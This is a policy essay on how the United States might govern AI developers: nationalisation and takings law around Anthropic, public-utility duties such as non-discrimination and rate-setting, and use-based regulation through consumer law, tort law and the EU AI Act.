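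Buying 51 percent of Anthropic's ordinary shares at the offering price would cost $765 billion, less than buying the whole company. That stake would give control of an ordinary company but not of Anthropic, because its ordinary shares do not carry most of the votes. According to Porcaro (2026), *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, a trust holds one special share that appoints a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds another with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on profits. Porcaro suggests that the government might take only those two shares and pay far less than the value of the company.

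The rule that compensation depends on the owner's loss partly supports this idea. The founders and trustees would lose control, which has some value, but no income. Porcaro thinks the ordinary shareholders would have a weak claim, because Anthropic's directors may already put its public mission ahead of profit and the company warns investors in its S-1 that the trust might act against their interests. Those investors could answer that they accepted this risk from the founders and the trust, not from the Pentagon. Another difficulty is that special voting shares in technology companies commonly convert into ordinary shares when they change hands. Porcaro expects lawsuits and sceptical judges. A court that saw the purchase as a way to run a trillion-dollar company without paying for it would probably look for a reason to raise the price.

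### The arguments for taking over

Aschenbrenner makes the security argument for a national project, in which the state would guard the weights and elected officials would decide how to use them. Porcaro adds possible triggers, such as a new war or a company close to building something it may be unable to control. This argument supports strict security and emergency powers, but it supports government ownership only if a private company cannot meet the same standards under contract. Private contractors have built and run much of the American nuclear arsenal.

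The argument from the left is about who holds power. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made it in an October 30 column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and expanded it three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy billionaires. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He observes that outsiders cannot tell whether such people are building an extinction machine or inflating a stock-market bubble. Either way, he thinks the public should take the companies and the owners "should get nothing". He suggests the government could use the Defense Production Act to do this.

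Ackerman is right that the public has a stake in risks this large and no vote on whether companies should run them. But his legal plan does not work, because the act no longer allows requisition and required payment when it did. Confiscation would need a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court willing to read the Fifth Amendment very differently. France also paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s, as a reader reminded Ackerman, and its Constitutional Council had blocked the first version of the nationalization law for paying shareholders too little.

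Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a different way for the government to acquire stakes in AI companies without paying for them. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares into a fund. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says an independent commission would manage the fund. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders argues that the public is owed a share because developers trained their models on humanity's collective work.

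The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) counters that the tax is in substance a taking. Taking half of a business is still a taking, and the Supreme Court has required compensation for a far smaller intrusion, a cable box on a landlord's roof. If calling something a tax were enough to avoid compensation, Congress could take half of anyone's house as a tax payable in land. The argument is persuasive, particularly because the bill is meant to secure control as well as revenue. Congress has wide power to tax, however, so a cash tax on AI profits, spent on the same public fund, would be much safer legally.

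### Control without ownership

Many people who study AI policy expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control gradually through export licences, military contracts, security rules and pressure over releases, rather than through a single state project. The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. Commerce's June order took two models off the market without the government buying a share or paying compensation.

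Regulation is cheaper than ownership because courts seldom treat it as a taking. Unless a rule physically takes property or destroys all its value, judges weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and the owner usually loses. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, analyses Congress's demand that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, sell the app or face a ban. TikTok called the forced sale an uncompensated taking, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in 2024, partly because a sale would have left ByteDance with something of value.

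But soft nationalization gives the government less control than the term tends to suggest. It works best when the government wants to stop something. Hegseth could not make Anthropic accept new terms for Claude, whereas an owner could have replaced the chief executive. The term describes well how Washington has treated developers so far, but soft control is a poor substitute for ownership if the government wants to decide what they build.

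### Concentrated power

The main political objection to a takeover is that it would give control of AI to whoever runs the government. *The Volokh Conspiracy* asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump to control the industry, and advises them not to create powers they would fear an opponent using. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) notes that each new communications technology has prompted calls for state control or ownership in the name of safety.

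Thierer's point about history is a weak answer to people who think this technology is different. The objection about power is harder to answer, especially for Ackerman, who also complains that the AI companies are becoming part of the security state, a process a takeover would complete. Sanders's commission is meant to solve this problem, but its independence would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its members. Private ownership also concentrates power, as the founders' voting share at Anthropic shows, but an unhappy customer can switch to a rival developer. A government that owned all the developers would remove that option, and it would also control the police, the courts' budgets and the army.

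### Staff and weights

Most of the value of the seized railroads and steel mills was in things that could not leave. Track stays where it is, and steelworkers in 1952 had few other places to make steel. Anthropic has about 5,000 employees, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. At the offering price, its market value is about $300 million per employee. Other companies own much of the computing power it uses.

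The government could not make those employees stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and many of the staff own shares, so compensation would give them large sums in cash and make leaving easier. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that these companies are "fickle and temperamental beasts", unlike steel foundries. The post also assumes that a determined government could rewrite any law in its way. That may be true of the Defense Production Act, but rewriting it would not stop engineers from resigning.

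The nuclear precedent is more encouraging for a takeover. Scientists stayed at Los Alamos for decades under a university contract, with good equipment and a mission many believed in. However, a physicist who wanted to design bombs had no private employer to go to. AI researchers could join a rival developer or move abroad, unless the government took over every American developer at once and foreign companies stopped hiring. Some would stay out of patriotism or interest in the work, but others have already quit over how their employers handle risk, and they might object just as strongly to working for the military.

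Model weights are much easier to seize than people, because the government could copy the file and leave the developer its own. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so the developer would have a claim. xAI has tried a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused to suspend the law in March, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. A developer whose unpublished weights were taken would have a far stronger case, since most of their value comes from secrecy. But if officials kept their copy secret and used it only for government work, the developer could still sell access to everyone else, and a court might award something closer to a licence fee than the price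 of the company.

A copy of the best current weights might be enough for a single military emergency, but it would soon be out of date, as OpenAI's rapid progress on the Zero Energy test suggests. To stay at the frontier, the government would also need the researchers. Keeping the existing managers and promising to return the company, as in 1917, would probably retain more researchers than permanent ownership would, but officials would still depend on the people whose decisions they had wanted to overrule.

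## The case for regulating AI as a public utility

Some lawyers and politicians want AI developers to have duties like those of electricity companies. These duties would give the public a say over AI without the cost of buying the developers. People in the industry like the comparison too. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as seeing a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water".

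### Few suppliers and many dependent businesses

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman make the fullest legal argument for utility regulation in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the AI industry into four layers, each dependent on the next: applications such as ChatGPT, models, cloud computing and chips. New applications appear almost daily, but a handful of companies control the layers beneath them. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing.

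The main cause is that training a model is very expensive, while answering one more question with it is cheap, so a company with many customers can undercut a smaller rival. In the extreme case, which economists call a natural monopoly, one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. According to *Our latest work* by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

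*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on hosted API access to AI models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. An API lets one company's software use another company's model. About half the startups in two recent groups at Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, were building AI applications, mostly on models they did not own.

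Supporters of utility rules fear that the companies in the lower layers will overcharge these customers, copy their products or cut them off. Antitrust law deals with some of this conduct, but usually after the harm and one lawsuit at a time. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want rules that apply in advance. They reject the complaint that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the industry's structure has changed much less than its products.

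Their best-known example is Windsurf, a startup whose programming tool ran on Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to Claude 3 Sonnet models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

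The episode shows that a developer can badly hurt a customer at very short notice, but it is weaker evidence of lasting control over the market. OpenAI never completed the purchase, a different company bought Windsurf, and by January 2026 Windsurf's users could choose from more than 20 models, with one based on Claude as the default.

### Which businesses the law treats as utilities

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's limit on what private grain warehouses could charge. Nearly all the grain that farmers sent east through Chicago went into warehouses run by nine firms, which agreed on their prices each year. The Court held that a business "affected with a public interest" must accept public control for the common good.

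Judges then argued for half a century about which businesses that phrase covered. In 1932 the Court decided that selling ice was an ordinary trade and struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence for it. The Court largely gave up the distinction in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, had sold milk below the state's minimum price. The dairy business was neither a monopoly nor a utility, but the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It said there was "no closed class or category" of businesses open to price control, and that a law only had to be reasonable.

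After *Nebbia*, the Constitution would not stop Congress from regulating AI prices just because AI is a new kind of business. But a regulator that sets prices too low for investors to earn a fair return may have committed a taking.

Common carrier law uses a different test. A common carrier, such as a railroad or a telephone company, must serve everyone on non-discriminatory terms. Where no statute settles whether a company is a common carrier, courts ask whether it holds itself out as willing to serve everyone. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit explained that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal with a customer and on what terms. The court added that for a communications company to qualify, its customers must also be able to send messages of their own choosing.

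A developer that sells API access at published prices to anyone with a credit card appears to meet the first condition, even if it has a usage policy, as long as the policy is the same for everybody. Large, individually negotiated contracts would not meet it. The second condition is harder to meet because a model writes its own words instead of delivering the customer's, as a telephone company does. A court is therefore unlikely to find that developers are already common carriers, so supporters would need new legislation.

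Sitaraman compares the test for which industries count as public utilities to a family resemblance; legislators have never used a strict checklist. Utilities tend to be services that other businesses need as an input, and they tend to have features that weaken competition, such as high switching costs. Past examples include blacksmiths, wharves and slaughterhouses. Hosted AI is already an input that other businesses need, but economists and developers dispute whether it has features that weaken competition.

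### The standard duties

Utility law is a set of separate duties, and legislators choose among them for each industry. Six are common:

- **A licence to enter.** A company needs official permission before it starts the business or builds a new plant.
- **A duty to serve.** It must accept every customer who meets its published terms and pays.
- **Just and reasonable rates.** A regulator can reject or set its prices.
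- **Non-discrimination.** It must give similar customers similar prices and quality.
- **Reliability.** It must keep the service running. A telephone company needs federal permission to withdraw a service from a community, and a comparable rule for AI would stop developers from retiring old models whenever they liked.
- **Separation of business lines.** It may not own certain businesses that depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods that they produced themselves.

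The proposals for AI differ mainly in which of these duties they would impose. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares large models with the electricity system and would require reasonable rates and access. Ramzanali and Rajan propose only a non-discrimination duty and adapt their draft wording from the 1934 law on telephone companies.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, relies on controlling entry to the market and separating lines of business. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she describes a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Every AI company would need a federal charter, much as a national bank does, and would have to pass government tests before releasing a model. A company that broke the charter's terms could lose its right to operate. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split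 Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, when asked on December 1, Jayapal said Amazon, which has its headquarters in Seattle, would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems. Her framework also borrows a good deal from weapons law, since she modelled the testing on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

State utility commissions already affect AI through the power supply. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) counts 27 states with pending legislation on how very large users, including data centres, connect to the grid and what they pay. These bills concern who pays for new power plants, and they put no duties on a developer towards the people who use its models.

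### Setting a price for a model

Commissions usually start from the total that a utility may collect from its customers in a year:

revenue = operating cost + allowed return × (asset value less depreciation)

Operating cost covers wages, fuel and one year's depreciation, which gradually repays investors for equipment as it wears out. The second part of the formula pays them a return on whatever they have not yet recovered. The commission divides the total by expected sales to get a price. Under *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), that price must be high enough for the company to keep its credit and attract new investment.

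Suppose a model provider owns one large data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical cost of a one-gigawatt centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, rounded here to $40 billion and $1 billion. Suppose also that the provider spends $5 billion a year on staff and research (an invented figure) and that the regulator allows a 10 percent return. If the centre lasts 20 years, depreciation is $2 billion a year. Annual costs, including depreciation, are then $8 billion. The allowed return on $40 billion is $4 billion, so the provider may collect $12 billion in its first year.

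Chips do not stay at the frontier for 20 years. If the provider has to write everything off in four years, depreciation rises to $10 billion a year and the first year's revenue to $20 billion, so customers pay two-thirds more for the same centre. Four years is a harsh assumption because the building outlasts the machines, but Epoch AI finds that servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning such a centre.

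Falling prices are a bigger problem than short lives. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year, 54 times faster than the price of electricity fell in the century to 1973. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

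The table applies that 13-fold fall to the four-year example. The last column shows the revenue the provider would receive each year if it kept selling the same number of answers as in the first year, at the market price.

| Year | Assets less depreciation | Allowed revenue | Market value of the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $30 billion | $19 billion | $1.5 billion |
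| 3 | $20 billion | $18 billion | $118 million |
| 4 | $10 billion | $17 billion | $9 million |

By the second year, the regulator's price is so far above the market price that it protects nobody. Each price would also be out of date by the time the regulator approved it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the fall in prices at about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, a commission that took nine months to decide a case would approve a price nearly seven times what the service cost by then.

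A real provider would do better than the table suggests, because it would run newer models on the same machines and sell better answers. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of computing power. Much of the gain must therefore come from better models, so an old data centre keeps its value longer than an old model. This makes the formula least suited to the cost of training. If a model cost $1 billion to train and was written off evenly over four years, it would still have a book value of $750 million after the first year, when customers could get the same performance elsewhere for a thirteenth of the price.

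If AI were regulated as a public utility, a regulator could leave investors to pay for obsolete models and failed training runs, though investors would then ask for a higher return on the next model. In *Market Street Railway v. Railroad Commission* (1945), which concerned a failing San Francisco streetcar company, the Supreme Court held that regulators need not protect a utility from losing value to competition. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), it let Pennsylvania bar utilities from charging customers for nuclear plants that the companies had planned sensibly and then cancelled.

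### The duty to serve and the freedom to refuse

The duty to serve has always had exceptions. An innkeeper could turn away a drunken guest, and an electricity company may disconnect a customer who does not pay. An electricity company has little reason to care how its customers use the current, and usually no way to know. A frontier model, however, processes the content of every request, and developers train their models to refuse some requests. A strict duty to serve all lawful users would therefore change what the product does as well as who can buy it.

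Many dangerous requests are lawful. A biologist might ask, for example, how to make a virus easier to grow in the laboratory. The question is legal, and the biologist may be working on a vaccine, but a developer may refuse to answer because it cannot tell this biologist from someone planning an attack. If developers could refuse only illegal requests, they would have to answer this one.

A railroad's duty to serve can extend even to dangerous cargo. In 2009 Union Pacific asked its federal regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, to confirm that it did not have to quote a price for carrying chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. A leak of the gas in a city could kill thousands, and the buyers had closer suppliers. The board ruled that a common carrier could not refuse a shipment that complied with other agencies' safety rules for chlorine just because it considered the risk too high.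 Under a similar statute for AI, a developer could lose the right to be more cautious than the government's safety agency requires.

Developers also refuse some uses on moral grounds. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of Claude, it was in effect asking for a duty to serve a single customer. A utility statute could extend that duty to all customers, including police forces, landlords and political campaigns.

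A non-discrimination rule is much easier to reconcile with safety. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination between similarly situated customers in price, speed, access or quality. A developer that bars every customer from using its model in autonomous weapons would probably comply, because it treats them all alike. It could also limit a model with strong hacking capabilities to vetted security firms, as long as every applicant faced the same test. But the rule would stop the developer from cutting off a startup because a competing developer was about to buy it.

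In the main text, Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule should have exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but their sample clause provides that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses a developer that does nothing about misuse, and does not clearly protect one that blocks a suspicious customer. This is easy to fix, but until it is, a developer worried about lawsuits might leave such a customer's account open.

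The argument for some duty to serve becomes stronger as AI becomes harder to live without. In *Access to Generative AI*, Chen (2026) argues that access to a new technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people cannot participate fully in society without it, and examines whether generative AI is following the same path. If it is, a person banned by every large developer would have a serious complaint. A right to reasons and an appeal when a developer closes an account would address much of that complaint without requiring developers to answer questions about viruses.

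### Chips, cloud computing and models

Chips are the weakest candidate for utility regulation. Sitaraman observes that utilities usually sell services rather than goods, because customers cannot store or resell a service and so depend on the provider every day. Someone who has bought a chip can use it for years without the maker's consent. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring chip designers and manufacturers to treat customers equally while supplies are short. This is a sensible emergency rule, but it does not turn those companies into utilities.

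Cloud computing fits the public utility model best. It has few providers, a fairly uniform service, and large physical sites comparable to power stations, so the rate formula works less badly for it than for AI models. There is also some evidence of favouritism. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a developer it had partnered with.

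Narechania and Sitaraman would prefer to separate cloud companies from the businesses that build on their services. Separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check what a company owns, whereas a company can hide favouritism in thousands of small decisions about speed and supply. Their reasoning is sound, but separation could have serious drawbacks. A complete split between infrastructure and AI systems, of the kind Jayapal describes, would also stop a developer from owning the data centres where it trains its models.

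Open access to the cloud raises a safety problem. A cloud company that had to accept all customers might have to rent servers to someone running a dangerous open-weight model. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves mention making cloud providers liable for harmful uses, or licensing their users, as ways to keep AI from bad actors. A duty to screen customers conflicts with a duty to serve everyone, so a statute that imposed both would have to specify which comes first.

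Equal treatment of business customers is the only utility duty that suits AI models. Price-setting suits them badly while prices are falling this fast, and a broad duty to serve conflicts with safety training. Even an equal-treatment rule would need a narrower definition than the one in Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, which covers anyone offering a system that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs. That definition includes spam filters, and the draft sets no minimum size.

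### The broadband precedent

Supporters could try to bypass Congress by asking an agency to apply an existing utility label to AI, but the history of broadband internet shows that this is risky. Ramzanali (2026), in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told senators that the lessons of telecommunications are "far from perfect analogs" for AI but offer some precedents.

Telephone, broadcasting and cable companies once had separate rules. As Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* recounts, digital technology then let the same network carry all three kinds of traffic, and Congress rewrote the law in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act imposes common-carrier duties on a "telecommunications service" but not on an "information service", and Congress did not make clear which category broadband belonged to.

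The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court deferred to that reading in 2005. The commission later tried to impose some equal-treatment rules without changing the label, but the D.C. Circuit struck most of them down in 2014 because the law forbids treating an information service as a common carrier. In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. It reversed itself in 2017 under President Trump and again in April 2024 under President Biden. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 classification and the 2017 reversal, since each was a permissible reading of an unclear statute.

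The Sixth Circuit ended the cycle on January 2, 2025. The Supreme Court had by then told judges to stop deferring to agencies, so the three-judge panel interpreted the 1996 act itself. It concluded that broadband providers offer an information service and set aside the 2024 order. Under the ruling, the commission had never been free to choose the category, though it had changed internet companies' category three times in under ten years.

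The case for classifying hosted AI as telecommunications would be weaker still. The act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", whereas a model produces new content. A chatbot fits the definition of an information service very well, because that definition includes a capability for "generating" information.

Ramzanali and Rajan also mention a Federal Trade Commission rule against unfair methods of competition as another route. They reasonably expect litigation, since in 2024 a federal judge in Texas set aside the commission's ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts and held that it had no power to make such rules. A state law might last longer. California passed equal-treatment rules for broadband in 2018 after the FCC repealed the federal ones, and the Ninth Circuit let them stand in 2022.

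A federal statute would be the safest legal basis for regulating AI as a utility, and Ramzanali and Rajan recommend one. It would need to name AI services. President Trump, who would have to sign it, has ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, so a non-discrimination rule has a better chance than Jayapal's charter while he is in office.

### Competition, speech and capture

Opponents of utility rules say the market is already competitive, with prices falling faster than any commission has ever achieved and leaders quickly losing their position. OpenAI's share of business spending on hosted models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so a company cannot profit from one good model for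 long.

Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies can be as harmful as a long one. A developer can do lasting damage to its customers during a six-month lead, and that lead might become permanent if models learn to improve themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will solve the problem, because most of them still need chips and cloud servers from the same few companies. They cite Amazon, which launched its own database service in 2019 based on the open-source product MongoDB.

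The objection is convincing against price controls, because customers hardly need a regulator to lower prices that have been falling 13-fold a year. It is less convincing against a non-discrimination rule, since Windsurf could not buy the model its users wanted, and cheaper alternatives did not immediately replace that model. The prediction about self-improving models is speculative, but it is a reason to have a rule ready before one company is far ahead.

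The speech objection depends on which duty the law imposes. A developer could cite *Moody v. NetChoice* to defend its choices about what a model should and should not say. In 2017 two D.C. Circuit judges defended the broadband rules by arguing that internet providers present themselves as neutral conduits, and noted that the rules would not cover a provider that openly offered an edited service. Developers advertise the character and judgement of their models, so they have a good claim to be treated like providers of an edited service. Courts have not settled the point. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to decide at an early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

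A law that forced a model to give any lawful answer would therefore be open to serious legal challenge. Barring a developer from charging one software company more than another would be much easier to defend, because that rule regulates a sale rather than the model's answers.

Critics on the right and left worry about capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Government officials suspect AI companies of seeking similar protection from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together.

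Sitaraman replies that people often mistake the normal purposes of utility law for capture. Some rules are meant to help an industry grow and others to protect one business from another, so companies sometimes benefit. That is true, but it does not excuse an agency that kept out every new competitor for four decades. Entry licensing caused that failure, and a charter for AI companies would risk the same result, particularly if established developers helped write the tests. Non-discrimination rules need no licence, and a startup can complain under them as soon as it opens, although it may hesitate to accuse the company whose model it depends on.

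## The case for treating AI as a general-purpose technology

People who classify AI as a general-purpose technology want separate rules for its different uses, as with electricity, where one official checks the wiring in a new house and another approves an electric wheelchair. The EU's rules for "general-purpose AI models" have a similar name but regulate the model itself.

### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

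The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). They wanted to explain how a few technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, drive growth across a whole economy. In their model, a better chip makes it worth designing a better hearing aid, and demand for hearing aids makes it worth improving the chip further. The chip maker and the hearing aid maker each ignore the other's gain when deciding how much to invest.

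Suppose a better AI model would cost $10 billion to develop and be worth $4 billion to each of five industries. The total benefit would be $20 billion, but a developer that could charge customers for only 40 percent of that would earn $8 billion and not build the model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that a market left to itself tends to innovate too little and too late. A large early customer can help, as the Pentagon and NASA did for semiconductors.

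The theory of general-purpose technologies is a theory of investment and does not address who should test a model or pay for an accident. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore does not imply any particular agency, licence or remedy. The case for use-based rules rests on a separate claim, that the harm a technology does depends on how people use it.

Economists need decades to establish that a technology has spread through most sectors, but a single product can qualify as a "general-purpose AI model" under the EU's AI Act on its first day of sale, even if hardly anyone buys it. Its maker then has legal duties.

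### The argument from diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain much more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first. Such technologies take decades to raise productivity, which gives rivals time to copy the invention. The lasting advantage goes to the country with enough ordinary engineers to adapt it to factories, farms and offices. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet American companies used computers more widely.

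A government that accepted this argument would spend money on training and adoption, and would worry about any law that kept good models away from ordinary businesses. Arms control would be especially harmful, because it would apply to every product that contains a controlled model. Ding and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about timing. A lead of a few months hardly matters if the benefits take 40 years to arrive, but it could matter a great deal if AI transforms warfare first. Ding's historical cases cannot settle this, because none of those technologies could help invent its own successor.

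In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to safety. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species that will act on the world by itself. Before a new method has its effects, companies have to build products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came only when they redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which took about 40 years.

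Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers cannot make a model safe by itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so much of the defence has to come from email filters and browsers. They therefore prefer making society more resilient to misuse over passing laws that restrict who may have a powerful model. Such restrictions work only while a few companies hold the technology, and they concentrate power in those companies.

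Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it takes effect. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials take years. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask how regulators could make trials quicker, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their view therefore supports a good deal of new law, mostly for hospitals, employers and agencies rather than for models.

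The three expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they call resilience the most neglected defence. But the bottlenecks they describe do not slow everyone equally. A hospital needs approvals, training and new procedures before it can use a model, while a criminal needs only access, which gives attackers the kind of advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Resilience is the right response, but the same slow organisations have to adopt it.

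### Consumer and tort law

Much of the law that a use-based approach needs already exists. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that a model used in hiring or lending raises the same concerns as older decision software, which employment and credit regulators already supervise. A model that drafts legal documents raises different concerns, such as false citations and leaks of client information. Where no specialist regulator is responsible, people can turn to consumer protection law and tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury.

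Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their central allegation that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy for the whole industry.

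These suits do not require a judge to decide what kind of technology AI is. State consumer laws generally forbid a company from misleading customers about something important to them, whether it sells chatbots or car seats. A state can often win without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone, and can ask for penalties and a court order changing the product or its marketing. But a deception claim depends on what the company told people, so a developer that promised less would be harder to sue, although many of these laws also forbid unfair practices.

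OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged injuries. Plaintiffs usually have to show that a defective product or the company's carelessness caused the harm. In 2025, a Florida judge left open whether a chatbot's output is speech but allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to go forward.

Wang and colleagues expect liability to work less well for companies further from the customer. Courts seldom hold a company responsible for harm it could not foresee, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A company that supplies a part for another's product is normally liable only if the part itself is defective or the supplier had a substantial role in fitting it. Courts can apply that rule only if they can tell the part from the whole, which is difficult when a customer has retrained a model for a new purpose, because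 the developer's work is no longer easy to separate from the customer's.

This problem does little to help OpenAI's defence in the ChatGPT cases, because OpenAI both makes the model and sells the finished product, and the danger of a chatbot talking to a suicidal teenager is easy to foresee. OpenAI would have a better defence if a small company had altered the model and sold it as a counselling app.

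A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 is a far more ambitious use of ordinary law. The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

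Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may be able to meet that test, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it diverted to fight the challenged practice. The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because the same court said in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that judges may not use the law's general ban on unfairness to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted. The developers can argue that California chose in 2025 to regulate frontier models rather than ban them. The nonprofits can answer that regulating an activity does not mean approving it, but a trial judge will probably hesitate to shut down an industry on that basis. Consumer and tort law work best when an identifiable person has already been harmed, and this suit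 concerns a catastrophe that has not happened.

### The EU's category

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. It sorts uses by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The next tier is high-risk uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and assisting surgeons. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, regardless of how customers use them.

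Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text of the AI Act's definition. A general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of different tasks competently, and be suitable for building into other products. The definition applies whether the company sells hosted access or publishes the weights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a rough test, which a model meets if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

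The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are, and a company from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. Every provider has four main duties:

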